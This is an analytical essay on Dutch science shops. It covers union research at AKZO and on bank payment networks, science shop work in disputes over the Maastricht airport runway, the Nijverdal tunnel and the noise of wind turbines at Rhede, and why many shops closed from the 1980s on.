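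In March 1978, after a year of mostly one-off requests from unions, the science shop began a project on the natural sciences and trade unions. Shop stewards at a large Amsterdam site of the chemical company AKZO asked for help because the site was losing about 50 jobs a year. About thirteen joint projects followed between May 1978 and February 1982. They showed that the union was negotiating with managers who did not choose the company's technology. AKZO's international divisions did that, matching research with future markets, while its national company dealt with the unions and the authorities. A survey of 37 alternative business plans by unions in Dutch industry found much the same. Almost all the plans responded to a threatened closure or reorganisation that resulted from an investment decision made higher up, and by then it was too late to propose a different technology.

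Banking looked more promising, because it was a domestic market with a strong public competitor. In 1981 the national union of service workers asked the shop about a plan to join the payment systems of the commercial banks and the Post Office in one electronic network. The planners expected it to eliminate 700 jobs. The researchers, working partly from the planners' figures, estimated about 2,500 and identified which groups of employees would suffer most. The union used their reports very effectively in the press and in Parliament.

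The researchers had also hoped to find a network design that would spare more jobs. They calculated what would happen if the banks and the Post Office merged their systems administratively, without the new technology, and found that almost as many jobs would disappear, in the same groups. The choice between a network with a central hub and one that linked all the institutions directly mattered a great deal to the banks and the Post Office, which were competing for position, but clerks would use much the same terminal either way. The union's problem was serious, but it did not involve an engineering question.

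Leydesdorff and van den Besselaar concluded that unions could obtain useful assessments of a technology's social effects but could not direct its development. Philips, by contrast, did the country's most advanced solid-state physics in its own laboratories and supplied the universities with professors. Its questions fitted academic programmes partly because it had helped to shape them. The founders had assumed that weaker groups mainly needed access to the university. The experience in Amsterdam suggests that access could get these groups an answer or an expert on their side, but that research on a question outside existing academic programmes would usually stop once the report was written.

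### The unions' complaint and the university's fund

In 1981 the FNV, the federation of Dutch trade unions, issued a report on its concerns about the science shops. According to Farkas, the unions had to wait a long time for a project to start and then wait again for the research, and they were getting better results by working directly with the faculties. The federation also doubted that the shops could fundamentally change university research, and it wanted a new structure within the university to bring unions and faculties together.

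This complaint was awkward because few clients had as much influence on the shop as the unions did. Leydesdorff and Ward observe that organisations with academics on their own staff may prefer to negotiate with departments themselves, since they already have the right contacts. Unlike a trade union federation, a group of women prisoners could not do this and needed a mediator. The better results of the direct route are therefore little evidence of how other clients would have fared without the shop. The unions may also have got better results because they knew the departments and could choose problems that somebody there already wanted to work on.

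The university responded by setting a goal of spending 15 per cent of its research budget on socially relevant research, and it established the Fund for Socially Relevant Research to carry this out. A committee that included union representatives distributed the money, using criteria much like those the shop applied to its clients. Fifteen per cent would have paid for the equivalent of 120 full-time staff, but the fund reached only 16, or about 2 per cent of the budget.

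Even so, the shop had never been able to offer sixteen salaried posts. The fund supported interdisciplinary projects, including one on welfare, the labour movement and social security and another on public health, as well as longer studies. The best known dealt with electronic payments, evidently the work for the bank employees, and produced 25 reports and articles. It is hard to imagine a thesis student doing it, because new and higher figures came out each time a parliamentary committee discussed the network, and the researchers had to revise their estimates. The fund thus removed at least one of Zaal's obstacles, the lack of time, and let researchers take up an applied problem without first finding a place for it in a department's programme.

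A series of drastic budget cuts in 1984 and 1985 ended the fund before it was clear whether the subjects would become established, though the shop survived. National policy had also changed by then. Smit describes the anniversary celebrations at Leiden University in February 1985. At the previous celebrations, ten years earlier, the university had debated its obligations to society. This time, activist students obstructed a speech by the minister of education because of his university cuts and rising tuition fees. That afternoon, the state secretary for economic affairs laid the foundation stone of an "Academic Business Center" and announced subsidies for the transfer of knowledge.

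Tilburg, whose board did use science shop questions in planning research, chose a cheaper approach. In 1984, as the cuts reached Amsterdam's fund, Tilburg's administration gave its science shop money for long-term projects. The shop paid for six-month preliminary studies meant to lead to doctoral proposals, and it usually matched what a department was prepared to spend on the researcher. According to Farkas, this budget was 135,000 euros in 2001 and supported eight long-term projects, on subjects from marriage ceremonies to groundwater use in North Brabant. Because a department normally had to pay part of the cost, a question went forward only if someone there also wanted to study it.

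## Science shop research in public disputes over an airport, a tunnel and wind turbines

Most clients came to a science shop with an immediate problem, and few hoped to change a university's research. Some were already in a dispute with an opponent that had its own experts, so they needed research that would answer their question and withstand criticism.

The most detailed accounts of such disputes come from Farkas, who was a doctoral student at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. After a 1997 pilot study with eight interviews at five universities, she did thirteen months of fieldwork in the Netherlands in 1998 and 1999. She filled in a questionnaire for each of the country's 33 science shops, using annual reports and follow-up interviews. She then observed two shops closely and three others for shorter periods, working mostly in Dutch and reading their minutes and letters.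 She interviewed 45 employees, clients, students and professors, and went back to a few of them as late as 2002.

She asked whether the shops persuaded scientists to work on a community's problems, whether they brought scientists and citizens into policy-making, and whether citizens took part in the research itself. She found that these aims could conflict. A client who helps design a study is more likely to get something useful from it, but will find it harder to present the study as independent.

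Her method is good for finding out how a project went and what the people in it thought, but it can't show how common such projects were or whether a report changed a decision. She found her interviewees by snowball sampling, in which each person suggests others, and she had no similar disputes without a science shop for comparison. She was also close to the people she studied. The shops gave her office space, arranged appointments and helped with translation. Henk Mulder of the Groningen chemistry shop commented on every chapter and put her up in his home for nearly a month. The shops planned to publish the thesis in Dutch and use it to strengthen their position at the universities, although they told her they did not expect only praise. She is open about all this, and her cases include plenty that is unflattering to the shops.

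### How many jobs a new runway would bring

Maastricht Aachen Airport, in the southern province of Limburg, had a north–south runway. In the early 1990s community and environmental groups stopped night flights from it. In October 1994 the national government began talks about adding an east–west runway, which might turn the small airport into a regional or even an international one. The airport said the new runway would create 1,280 jobs directly and another 5,000 indirectly. This was a powerful argument in Limburg, where the decline of mining had put many people out of work.

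Hub Bemelmans, the director of the Environmental Federation of Limburg, suspected that the airport had inflated its figure. It had not mentioned, for example, that many of the jobs would be temporary. His federation already opposed the runway because of the noise, the loss of animal habitat and the ecological effects of flying. In December 1994 he asked the Maastricht science shop to examine the airport's economic evidence. The federation belonged to a strong national organisation with some scientists of its own, so it could have done the work itself. But Bemelmans told Farkas that people would then have called the result biased, "because we did it, and it is our interests at stake".

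Jo Haesen, the mediator, formed a committee with Bemelmans, economics professor Hans van Mierlo and Xander Koolman, a student who received a stipend. Koolman had been active on regional economic policy in the political party D66 and wanted to see how politicians use economic research. The committee decided to test a single number, the 1,280 direct jobs.

Its members doubted that a written survey would produce reliable data, so Koolman telephoned the directors of companies in the region. He began by asking why they had chosen their location. Several questions later, he asked the key question, "If the airport closed tomorrow, what consequence would this have for your company?" If a director said it would have none, Koolman concluded that the company's jobs did not depend directly on the airport. A few days after each call, he faxed the director a summary of the answers and said he would assume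 his figures were right unless he heard otherwise. His total was 417 new jobs as a direct result of the runway, about a third of the airport's figure.

The report then had to come out quickly because a consultancy was about to publish its own study of the airport. A lobbyist warned Bemelmans that Koolman's work would be wasted if it appeared after that study. The committee helped Koolman to finish, and the shop faxed the report to a member of parliament before sending it to the printer. Haesen remembered feeding thirty pages into the fax machine at night, before the press, the province or the airport had seen them. A man from the provincial government came to the door at half past eight the next morning to ask for a copy.

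R. B. Lenterman, the airport's director, responded with a letter in the provincial newspaper about "the youngster" and his "little report". He later called Koolman a "mischievous youngster from a science boutique". Another article complained that Koolman had been a student for seven years without graduating. The head of a large shipping company in the survey publicly accused Koolman of falsifying data and said they had never spoken. According to Koolman, the man later admitted that his parent company had pressed him to say this. Van Mierlo and the chair of the shop's advisory board wrote to the newspapers in Koolman's defence. The shop had also planned a conference on the runway's effects on health and employment, where students from four projects would present their work. It cancelled the conference at the last minute because several speakers had withdrawn.

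In 1996 Lenterman wrote to the governor of Limburg that the shop's latest three reports on the airport were bad science, and asked the governor to use a personal connection with the chairman of the university's board against them. He explained that the press would misinterpret the airport's motives if it approached the university directly. The governor wrote to the chairman the same day and asked for confirmation that the reports were "worthy of the university name they carry". The letters were on their way to a confidential archive when a local journalist obtained them and gave a copy to Bemelmans, who faxed it to the shop. The committee drafted a reply, and the Maastricht daily paper printed the exchange.

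The letters show how much the shop's usefulness depended on the university. If the board had disowned the reports, Bemelmans would have lost the independent backing he had come for. The board did not disown them, and some months later senior administrators visited the shop to learn about its work. Haesen thought the visit strengthened the shop's position.

The provincial and national governments postponed the expansion. Farkas believes that the shop's research helped the federation make its case, which seems likely, since the airport put so much effort into dealing with it. But she does not show that the number 417 was decisive. Other reports were circulating, and the runway's opponents had already won the dispute over night flights without this one.

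### Whether the method favoured the client

Some of Lenterman's accusations concerned checkable facts. He said Koolman had not questioned several of the companies named in the report. Notes of the calls and copies of the faxes would have settled this, but Koolman had thrown most of them away by the time he needed them. Haesen admitted this was a "huge failure" by the shop, and Farkas recommends that shops keep the files of any project that may become controversial.

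Lenterman also called the questions misleading. Haesen agreed that the survey's most important question was hidden, but said this was meant to get more honest answers. That was reasonable, because a director who knew the survey's purpose might have exaggerated the airport's importance, since nearby companies could expect to gain from a bigger one. The opening question about location let directors mention the airport unprompted or leave it out, which seems fairer than asking outright how many people they would hire if the government built a runway.

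The weakness is that Koolman asked about the closure of the existing airport, while the airport's claim was about jobs that a new runway would add. A transport company that could survive the closure might still hire people if freight traffic grew, and a company that would move to Limburg only after the runway opened would not have been among those he phoned. Both gaps probably made his number too low. Farkas does not explain how Koolman got from existing jobs to future ones. Treating silence as agreement could also have introduced errors in either direction.

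The survey was therefore more useful for questioning the airport's figure of 1,280 than for establishing the true one. Koolman said that his report also showed how the airport had calculated its figure and why its assumptions were wrong. That argument did not depend on the telephone responses and may have been the stronger part of his work.

"You can choose a method that is favorable to the client," Haesen told Farkas, adding that a science shop is not really independent in its choice of research question. He still thought the result was clear enough. Koolman understood why the federation wanted the airport's data to look as bad as possible, but said that a researcher could not go along with that and could instead look at the whole debate, then concentrate on one questionable statistic.

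Koolman's distinction is reasonable, but it leaves a bias in place. The committee did not ask him to check the federation's own claims. A shop that tests only the numbers its clients dislike can report every result honestly and still produce reports that all favour the same side. This matters less when the other side can pay for its own studies, as an airport can. It also helps to state in the report who asked the question. Van Mierlo claimed only that the university's logo on the cover showed readers that the researchers did not depend on the client for money.

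The client's part in the editing is harder to defend. The shop regarded the survey and its analysis as research, but not the wording of the public report, so it saw no harm in letting Bemelmans comment on drafts. Koolman wondered whether he could still trust his results after accepting the committee's suggestions. He decided that he could, but he had also noticed that small changes in phrasing "made big differences for the meaning".

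Koolman had expected people to question his results, but he was shocked when they attacked him personally. He was glad to leave Limburg because he thought the publicity would hurt his chances of finding work there. By the time Farkas interviewed him, he was an economics researcher in Rotterdam. The affair had left him much less interested in politics, and he no longer really believed in objectivity. He said that anyone who wanted economic arguments could simply buy them. Farkas points out that few science shop projects became this controversial. When one does, a student who represents it in public is vulnerable.

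### A student who stayed away from the cameras

The University of Twente's science shop, in Enschede, dealt with a milder dispute in the town of Nijverdal. A main road ran through the shopping area, and the municipality wanted to put the traffic into an 800-metre tunnel. A residents' group called Safe Traffic for Our Future argued that the planned tunnel was too narrow and would push local traffic into neighbouring streets. Eleven members wrote their own report, with traffic statistics and drawings of the foundations, but the municipal council told them it was biased. Their leader, Johan Deurlo, then asked the shop for a "cheap, independent, professional opinion".

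The first student on the project estimated that the tunnel could reach its capacity as early as 2021. A member of the council disputed her data and methods point by point. Meanwhile, the municipality had hired consultants, who forecast only limited growth in traffic. Deurlo therefore returned to the shop, which found a second student, Annemarie Rodenhuis, to assess the consultants' forecast. She concluded that it was generally too optimistic.

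Rodenhuis had expected to spend 40 hours on a seven-page report. It took her 140 hours and ran to 35 pages, partly because she had to attend meetings and work out what each side believed and why. Deurlo kept sending her newspaper articles and new leads until she limited her contact with him so that she could finish. Her supervisor ran his own consultancy for most of the week, and she tried to keep the residents away from him so that they would not ask him for free advice. She later thought she would have done better with more of his help.

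Near the end of the project, in the middle of her exams, Rodenhuis dropped in at the shop. She learned that the residents would hand her report to the municipality that evening, that a regional television station was covering the story, and that she had an hour to catch the train. She went home instead, and the shop's coordinator, Dick Schlüter, went in her place. On the news that night she heard him mention only the data that supported the residents. She said that all the nuance was gone and that she was happy to have stayed at home. Schlüter, a former journalist, told Farkas that the press had taken his words out of context, and he agreed that Rodenhuis had been right not to go.

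Farkas sees this as a missed opportunity. She argues that students can learn a lot from following their findings into public debate, and that a university student who knows the case well makes the client look more credible. But Rodenhuis had good reasons to refuse. She was shy, had no time to prepare, and believed that the media ignore inconclusive data.

Because she refused, someone whose job included getting publicity for the client explained the report on television instead. The researcher knows best what the results do not prove, and is probably the person most likely to say so. Mulder did this in the Steenwijk carpet factory dispute, when he told a room that included his own clients that toxic emissions were not currently a problem. But Mulder was a salaried chemist with ten years' experience at his shop. If a shop wants a student to do the same, it should at least give the student more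 than an hour's notice and send the supervisor along.

Rodenhuis and Deurlo also disagreed about whether the evening had been a success. Deurlo and Schlüter had planned the handover so that the municipality could forward the report to the national public works agency and quietly back away from its own plan. The municipality did forward it, which pleased Deurlo, but Rodenhuis had wanted somebody to consider her analysis. "Everyone was passing it on, and no one was going to read it!" she said. In 2001 the tunnel was still at the planning stage. A year later Rodenhuis was working for a company that forecast the capacity of roads and other infrastructure, and she had come to think that residents like Deurlo were experts too.

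### Wind turbines on quiet nights

The researcher in the third dispute was a physicist on a science shop's staff who could work on the problem for years. In 2001 seventeen wind turbines began operating at Rhede in Germany, close to the Dutch village of Bellingwolde and about 500 metres from the nearest house. A German study had predicted at most 43 decibels at the houses, 2 decibels below the German limit, and a Dutch consultancy expected the wind farm to meet Dutch limits too. Yet people up to 1,900 metres away complained about the noise, especially in the late evening and at night. The operator declined to act because the noise complied with the limits on paper. The residents lost a case in Germany on procedural grounds and needed expert evidence for a Dutch court.

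They turned to the Science Shop for Physics in Groningen, where Frits van den Berg worked mostly on noise problems. One of the residents, Walter Flight, told van den Berg that he could see the turbines spinning fast while the air in his garden was completely calm. Van den Berg recalls in his doctoral thesis, *The sound of high winds* (2006), that he recognised the effect at once because he taught it in a course, and then wondered why none of the experts on turbine noise had taken it into account.

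To predict how loud a turbine will be, a consultant needs to know how hard the wind blows at the hub, the centre of the rotor. At Rhede the hubs were 98 metres above the ground, but the standard reference height for wind speed is 10 metres. Consultants converted one speed into the other with a formula called the logarithmic wind profile:

v(h) = v(ref) × log(h / z) / log(h(ref) / z)

Here v(h) is the wind speed at height h, v(ref) is the speed at the reference height h(ref), and z is the roughness length, which expresses how much the surface slows the wind. Van den Berg used a roughness length of 0.03 metres, for land with low vegetation. The formula then gives a wind speed at the hub 1.4 times that at 10 metres, so a wind of 4 metres per second at 10 metres corresponds to about 5.6 at the hub. A roughness length of 0.05 metres gives about 5.7, so the exact choice makes little difference.

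The formula leaves out whether the ground is warming or cooling the air. It works when friction with the ground creates enough turbulence to mix the slow air near the surface with the faster air above it. By day, warm air rising from the ground adds to the mixing. On a clear night with little wind, the ground loses heat and cools the air just above it. This cold, heavy air stays low and vertical movement dies down, a condition meteorologists call stable. The layers can then move at very different speeds, with hardly any wind in a garden and a strong wind 100 metres up.

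For these conditions van den Berg took another formula from a German guideline on air quality:

v(h) = v(ref) × (h / h(ref))^m

The exponent m rises with the stability of the air, and in very stable air it is 0.41. The wind at the hub is then about 2.5 times as fast as at 10 metres above the ground, so a wind of 4 metres per second at the lower height is 10 metres per second at the hub. The turbines at Rhede reached their top speed of 22 revolutions per minute at 12 metres per second. They could therefore run close to full speed while people on the ground felt only a gentle breeze.

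For *Effects of the wind profile at night on wind turbine sound*, van den Berg (2003) and a physics student, Richard de Graaf, left an unmanned station near the wind farm from May to September 2002. It recorded sound and wind for 1,435 hours, 417 of them at night, first 400 metres from the turbines and then 1,500 metres away. Van den Berg used only periods when the sound was steady enough for the turbines to be the main source. At the nearer position, these periods made up 72 per cent of the time at night but only 4 per cent during the day, so an inspector who came at noon could easily have missed the noise people were complaining about.

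The operator had promised data on the turbines' speed and power but withdrew the offer after the measurements had started, so Van den Berg had to find the speed by counting the blades as they passed the mast. He established that noise rose steeply with speed. By his formula, a turbine that turns twice as fast is about 20 decibels louder.

At the wind speeds most common at night, the sound 400 metres away was up to 15 decibels above the prediction. A 15-decibel increase is about thirty times as much sound energy, and most people would hear it as nearly three times as loud. The average levels at night agreed with the formula for stable air to within half a decibel. The highest levels implied a wind at the hub 3.7 times as fast as at 10 metres. At 1,500 metres the excess reached 18 decibels, although van den Berg attributed 3 of those decibels to errors in the standard model of how sound travels.

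The wind farm's maximum noise level was only about 2 decibels higher than predicted, but consultants had made a larger error about when it would occur. They had expected it only in strong winds, when the sound of trees and grass would partly mask the turbines. It also occurred on quiet nights, when there was little else to hear. Dutch noise limits depended on the wind speed at 10 metres, so the turbines could be running almost at full power when the limit for a gentle breeze applied.

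The residents had also described a thumping sound. A 2002 consultants' report had stated that wind turbines did not produce impulsive noise, but outside a house 750 metres away van den Berg recorded pulses about once a second, which matched the rate at which blades passed the masts. A single turbine made pulses of about 1 decibel. When two or three turned almost in step, their pulses coincided and grew to about 3 or 5 decibels. Consultants normally measured beside one turbine, where they could not hear the combined pulses.

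These results were much harder to dismiss than a telephone survey. Van den Berg also calculated the sound at 400 metres from measurements next to the turbines, and on average the result was within 0.1 decibels of what his station had recorded. Anyone with the same equipment could repeat the work. But he had studied only one wind farm, and his data on air stability came from a weather station 40 kilometres away. Noise levels were also higher than predicted on many nights when that station reported that the air was not stable.

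He answered part of this in his thesis with a year of wind measurements from Cabauw, in the west of the country, which showed similar differences between day and night. They also showed that a turbine 80 metres high would generate 14 to 20 per cent more electricity in a year than wind companies had predicted by applying the usual formula to the wind at 10 metres.

They did not welcome the research. A group representing the industry paid a consultant for a second opinion. According to van den Berg, it raised only procedural objections. He cites this opinion under the name Kerkers, which is also the name on the Dutch noise forecast for Rhede. The group then told the press that the science shop had made a fuss without adding anything new. Van den Berg's results soon appeared in a scientific journal, and consultants and worried residents in other countries began writing to him. Peer review gave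 him a defence that Koolman, whose report was faxed out before it was printed, did not have.

The government moved slowly. In the summer of 2004 the environment ministry advised developers to investigate wind conditions at new sites. In January 2006 the public authorities responsible for wind energy acknowledged that the problem needed attention, but announced no action. When van den Berg defended his thesis that May, consultants still used the old procedure in all but one project. Mulder writes that the research disproved official models and led to changes in policy after five years, but he does not say which rules changed.

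Better predictions of the sound would not have ended all the complaints. Van den Berg (2009), in *Why is wind turbine noise noisier than other noise?*, noted that people near modern wind farms find the turbines more annoying than other major sources of noise at the same sound level. Rapid fluctuations in the sound, the noise at night, the sight of the turbines and a feeling that other people get the benefits may each be partly responsible.

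### What Farkas concluded

Van den Berg and Mulder were unusual because they were scientists who worked for a science shop. Farkas found that the shops were generally better at recruiting students than at recruiting scientists or professional researchers. Shops inside faculties involved scientists somewhat more often because they had some on staff, and she thought centralised shops could do as well if they had the money to hire some.

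Because the shops relied on students, clients did not always get the kind of research they had expected. Osmose, an organisation that asked the Nijmegen shop about minority entrepreneurs, had an economics project in mind, but a cultural anthropology student took it on. Osmose was still satisfied, and the research helped it see its work differently.

Clients valued the university's independence at least as much as its knowledge. They stressed that a report came from the university and played down that an undergraduate had written it. Farkas had expected to find citizens doing research alongside scientists, but this was the least common way of working. Clients helped to shape the question and commented on drafts, but many preferred not to do more, because a report was more useful in a dispute if they had visibly kept their distance from the research.

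Van den Berg was again an exception. Before the work at Rhede, he had lent meters to people who complained of low-frequency noise. He had noticed that when a researcher came along, they grew tense and could no longer say whether they heard anything. He told Farkas that he cared more about finding out what was going on than about who took the measurements. He had also advised a national standards body to let people collect their own data after some training.

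Farkas also asked whether science shops could work outside the Netherlands. Dutch politics relies heavily on negotiation, and experts often supply the figures that the parties agree on. This gave university reports some weight, but it also made everyone anxious to look neutral. She concluded that Dutch conditions had both helped and hindered the shops, and that other countries could adopt the idea. She was less certain what would happen if a shop's findings harmed a company that paid for the university's research, because no university in her cases had faced that situation.

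The most common complaint was about time. In 2000 the Twente shop dropped 37 questions, either because the client had found help elsewhere or because no student had turned up soon enough. Political deadlines made the problem worse. Koolman's report was ready in time only because the shop was paying him and a committee helped with the last edits. Haesen told Farkas that the shop should ask its clients what had gone right and wrong, but already knew the main fault: "It always takes too long!" Bemelmans, who had used several science shops, said that a client who thought of a good project during the summer holidays had to wait until the end of September even to ask for it.

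## Why many science shops closed from the 1980s on

Most of the science shops that copied the Dutch idea in the 1980s had closed by the early 2000s. According to Fischer and colleagues, Germany went from about 25 shops to three. France had about 15 at the end of the 1980s and later had none, and the two Belgian shops, at Leuven and Ghent, also closed. Denmark kept its five, one for each major university, and the Netherlands still had more than a dozen.

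These figures are rough because some shops exist on paper after their work has stopped, and some offices do similar work under another name. Germany also had 18 "co-operation offices" that served trade unions. In December 2001 the European Commission still listed France among the main countries with science shops, although a project it had funded reported that year that every French shop had closed. The Dutch figure depends on what counts as a shop. Farkas listed 33 in 1998 and 1999, but only eight were centralised, and the rest were offices inside faculties, often several to a university. The fall in Germany and France is too large for these counting problems to explain.

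### Borrowing the Dutch idea

The Dutch invented science shops but at first did little to spread them abroad. Farkas reports that there were no published manuals and few articles in English, and that the coordinators had little time for foreign visitors. In the encyclopedia entry *Science Shops*, Peter Lévesque credits articles in *Nature* in 1979 and *Science* in 1984 ("Science Shops Flourish in Europe") with helping to spread the idea to Germany, France and Denmark. Smit notes that in May 1984 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* ran a headline saying that the people who ran science shops were having a hard time.

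The new shops came out of protest movements, above all the environmental movement. In Germany they grew from citizens' initiatives, which were local campaign groups, and many worked with the new university departments of environmental science. In Denmark, academics who had joined the campaign against nuclear power tried to meet public demand for information about it. Fischer and colleagues describe the Danish shops as having a political programme of democratisation and equality, and the shops did not claim to be neutral intermediaries.

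French shops mostly operated outside the universities and depended on public grants. The government severely cut these grants in the 1980s, and eventually all the shops closed.

### The Dutch closures

The first Dutch shop to close was in Zeeland, a province with no university, and had a similar weakness. It had begun as one of the independent research institutes of the late 1970s, and the education ministry gave it start-up money for four years. After that, trade schools, the province or companies were supposed to pay. The shop had ties to the universities at Wageningen and Rotterdam, but both were far away and already paid for their own shops. The trade schools liked the idea but were being completely reorganised.

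Marijke Dohmen, a recent graduate, helped to set up the Zeeland shop in the public library, where people could easily find it. Lobbying and practical arrangements then took up all the available time. "I never even got to the part about reaching out to prospective clients," Dohmen told Farkas. The shop closed after four years.

Leiden's shop had money, clients and a good reputation, and it celebrated its fifteenth anniversary in September 1995. In March 1996 the university withdrew the shop's budget of 800,000 guilders, about 363,000 euros. The national government had told the university to cut costs, and the administrators decided that the shop was not part of their "core business" of education and research.

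Marja van den Sigtenhorst, one of the coordinators, said that the decision came as a complete surprise. Looking back, she thought she might have seen it coming, but she did not have good contacts among the administrators who made policy. The shop organised a campaign of letters from professors and clients and got articles into the newspapers. The campaign led only to a task force to decide how the shop's research budget of 300,000 guilders could serve similar needs. The staff took this to be the end and began to apply for other jobs, which van den Sigtenhorst observed makes an organisation easier to abolish.

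Some later accounts date the closure at Leiden to 1998. Both dates may be right, since a shop can lose its budget in one year and close in another.

The closing date is less certain for the central shop at the University of Amsterdam, which had outlived the university's fund for socially relevant research. According to later accounts, it closed by the early 1990s after more than twenty years. That fits if one counts from the volunteers and their box of cards in about 1970, but twenty years from the university's recognition of the shop would be 1998. Any date in the 1990s seems possible. The accounts are more consistent about the causes, which were budget cuts, a more entrepreneurial university and a reorganisation that moved some staff elsewhere and led others to resign. The shop briefly tried other ways of working and paying for itself. Amsterdam's separate chemistry shop still had a director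 in 1998, when Farkas interviewed him.

The science shops at Delft and Nijmegen came under pressure in 2000 and 2001, when each had just lost a long-serving director. Joop Busquet of Delft died in 2000, and Brigit Fokkinga left Nijmegen for another career.

Fokkinga described her shop's history to Farkas in three stages. For its first ten years it was political, had close ties to local movements and kept its office in the town. For the next ten it was a professional part of the university, and it kept its identity by asking for little and finding resources elsewhere. In the third stage it needed allies. It joined a department called University and Society, which was too loose a federation to survive, and then tried the communications and marketing department, where it would have had to give up its identity. After two new people joined the university's board, she said, everything became a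 matter of centralisation, control and core business. She said that the shop's fall had "nothing to do with the quality" of its work. A former director would be likely to say this, but the Leiden shop also had a good reputation when it lost its funding.

### Groningen and Rotterdam

The chemistry shop at Groningen faced closure six years before Leiden. In 1990 its director, Karin Ree, learned that university cuts would remove the shop's main subsidy and that the chemistry department had no real interest in continuing to support it. Ree was due to lose the job on 1 January 1991.

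Many of the department's own chemists disagreed, and the shop had just enough time to organise. It split the campaign with the Wadden Association, an environmental group and frequent client, which looked for support in the region while the shop campaigned inside the university. A local radio station urged listeners to send the university postcards, and one wrote that "science is nothing without society, society is nothing without science". Letters also came from municipalities, health departments, politicians, students and the other Groningen shops.

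The most useful letter may have come from a professor of energy and environmental studies whose group had long-term research projects with the shop. The professor explained that this cooperation depended on the shop's permanent place in the chemistry department. The department renewed the funding for four years. Ten years and almost a thousand projects later, Ree was still working there, and the University of Groningen's *Jaarbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of its science shops, still mentions Ree.

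Rotterdam's science shop came closer to closing. In 1997 cuts reduced its budget from 380,000 guilders to 80,000, a tenth of what Leiden had lost the year before. The shop was able to stay open because the School for Humanities and Social Sciences gave it an office. The remaining money probably paid for no more than one salary, so Rotterdam seems a lesser success than Groningen.

### Pressures on every shop

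Wachelder (2003) argues that the Dutch shops coped with these years differently because they had different, mostly unspoken, ideas of how to democratise science. In Fischer and colleagues' summary, Wachelder attributes the closures to falling state funding, a changed political climate, stricter study programmes and greater pressure on staff to publish. All four affected Dutch universities generally, so they help explain why shops were in trouble from the 1980s on more than why the Leiden shop closed and the Groningen shop did not.

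Budget cuts played a part in almost every closure, but also in both cases where a shop was rescued. The Rotterdam shop lost nearly four-fifths of its money and stayed open. Even in Denmark, where the number of shops held steady, the University of Copenhagen closed the one at its natural science faculty as part of a large budget reduction. Farkas reports that Dutch universities also scaled back individual departments and in many cases eliminated them. Cuts explain why university boards looked for something to close, but not why some of them chose the science shop. Zeeland is the exception, because there was no university there to make that choice.

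Shorter degrees made it harder to recruit students everywhere. By the late 1990s, students who took more than four years risked having to repay the state for their education. Some could also earn more elsewhere. Christine Mourits, who did a paid project for the Maastricht shop, told Farkas that a company would have paid much more and that companies worked on social problems "at a bigger scale". But Dutch student numbers doubled from about 175,000 in 1980 to 350,000 in 2000. Shops that had switched to thesis research could choose from many more students, though each had less time.

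The pressure to publish also affected every university, including Twente, where a mathematician on the science shop's own committee complained about it but the shop survived. Leiden's shop did well by the usual measures, including the number of reports it produced, so it had evidently found enough students and supervisors. A shortage of students or reluctance among professors therefore cannot be the main reason it closed.

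The student movement had faded long before most of the Dutch shops closed, and the shops had learned to manage without its volunteers. But students who needed a thesis were much less likely to defend a shop's budget than activists on the university council had been. This was also true at the shops that survived.

### Transfer offices and better-equipped clients

Transfer offices look like a more specific cause, because they did for companies what the shops did for community groups. From 1979 the Dutch government wanted a national network of these offices to help small and medium-sized firms use academic knowledge. According to Smit, the state promised to pay their staff for five years, after which the offices were to fund themselves through contract research. Some offices asked the science shops for advice, since the shops had a decade of experience with questions from outside the university.

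An early version at Eindhoven worked much as a science shop does. It received 140 questions from companies in its first year, disregarded 40, and passed the rest to the business department at Tilburg or to other institutes. Like the founders of the science shops, its founders expected practical problems to benefit the researchers.

In 1985 a new law made the transfer of knowledge for the benefit of society a third task of universities, alongside teaching and research. For a while universities cited their science shops as evidence that they were useful to society, but the law ruled out permanent funds for the task. The member of parliament who proposed the clause mainly had contract research and transfer offices in mind, and the minister, Wim Deetman, wanted universities to do something with their knowledge, preferably for a fee. Smit also points out that stricter planning of research left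 academics less freedom to take on a science shop's question.

National policy had clearly turned towards companies, but particular Dutch closures are hard to link to transfer offices. Universities asked many science shops to merge with a transfer office or start charging clients, and most of the shops refused. The Twente shop was part of its university's transfer office until 2000 and the Maastricht shop had also belonged to one, yet both were still open when Farkas finished her thesis. The transfer offices themselves eventually closed or merged with other parts of the universities.

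Many client groups had also hired their own experts, but this too had ambiguous effects. Some still preferred a science shop, as the environmental federation in Limburg did in the airport dispute. The loss of clients was probably most serious in Amsterdam, where the unions, the shop's most powerful clients, had begun to go straight to the faculties. The Groningen shop, by contrast, benefited from having a client that could organise a regional campaign. A shop with only small, poor clients would have had nobody to do this. Fischer and colleagues think the lack of such support is one reason shops were among the first things universities cut.

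### The universities' case

Leiden's administrators faced a deficit, but they also argued that the faculties were already doing the socially responsible research that the founders of the science shops had wanted. This was partly true. As Farkas observes, the Dutch government had by then adopted many of the aims of the earlier social movements, and it was reasonable to ask whether a university still needed a special office for them.

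An administrator could also have argued that students did not need a science shop to find a thesis topic. Professors often expected them to choose one that fitted the professor's own research, and companies offered internships. A mediator's salary may then have seemed a lot to pay for theses that students would have written anyway.

The weakness of this argument is that it considers only the university's point of view. A professor's research on air pollution is useful, but the professor chooses the question, and a residents' group with a different question has no obvious person to ask. A student who loses a thesis topic from a science shop will find another, but the residents may not find another student to research their question. Most of a science shop's benefits go to people who have no say in the university's budget, so a board that defines its business as education and research can overlook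 them even when its calculations are correct.

The shops also found it hard to show what they had achieved. The totals in their annual reports could jump from one year to the next because several projects finished at the same time. Farkas thought such figures often did not reflect what the shops had accomplished. Much of their work also ended up as grey literature, reports that few people outside the project would find. A board that knew a shop only from these documents could judge its cost much more easily than its value.

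At Groningen, the professor's letter countered the core-business argument by describing the shop as a partner in the university's own research. Tilburg's board had a similar reason to keep its shop, because it used science shop questions when planning research. Leiden's shop also had letters from professors, but they did not save it, so academic support was not enough by itself.

### Who stood up for the shop

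The shops that survived differed from those that closed mainly in having someone inside the university who was able and willing to keep them going. Groningen had chemists who could persuade their own department, and Rotterdam had a school with a spare room. Zeeland had no university at all, Leiden's coordinator lacked contacts among the administrators, and Nijmegen's shop moved between administrative departments without finding a secure place. In Amsterdam, the chemistry shop, which was inside a faculty, outlasted the central one.

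Central shops could still survive, as those at Twente, Maastricht and Tilburg did through the 1990s. A faculty could also drop its shop as easily as a board could, as Groningen's chemistry department nearly did. Groningen's supporters had an easier task than Leiden's. They had some months to persuade one department to keep what seems to have been a very small operation, while Leiden's had to persuade a university to give back 800,000 guilders after it had announced its decision.

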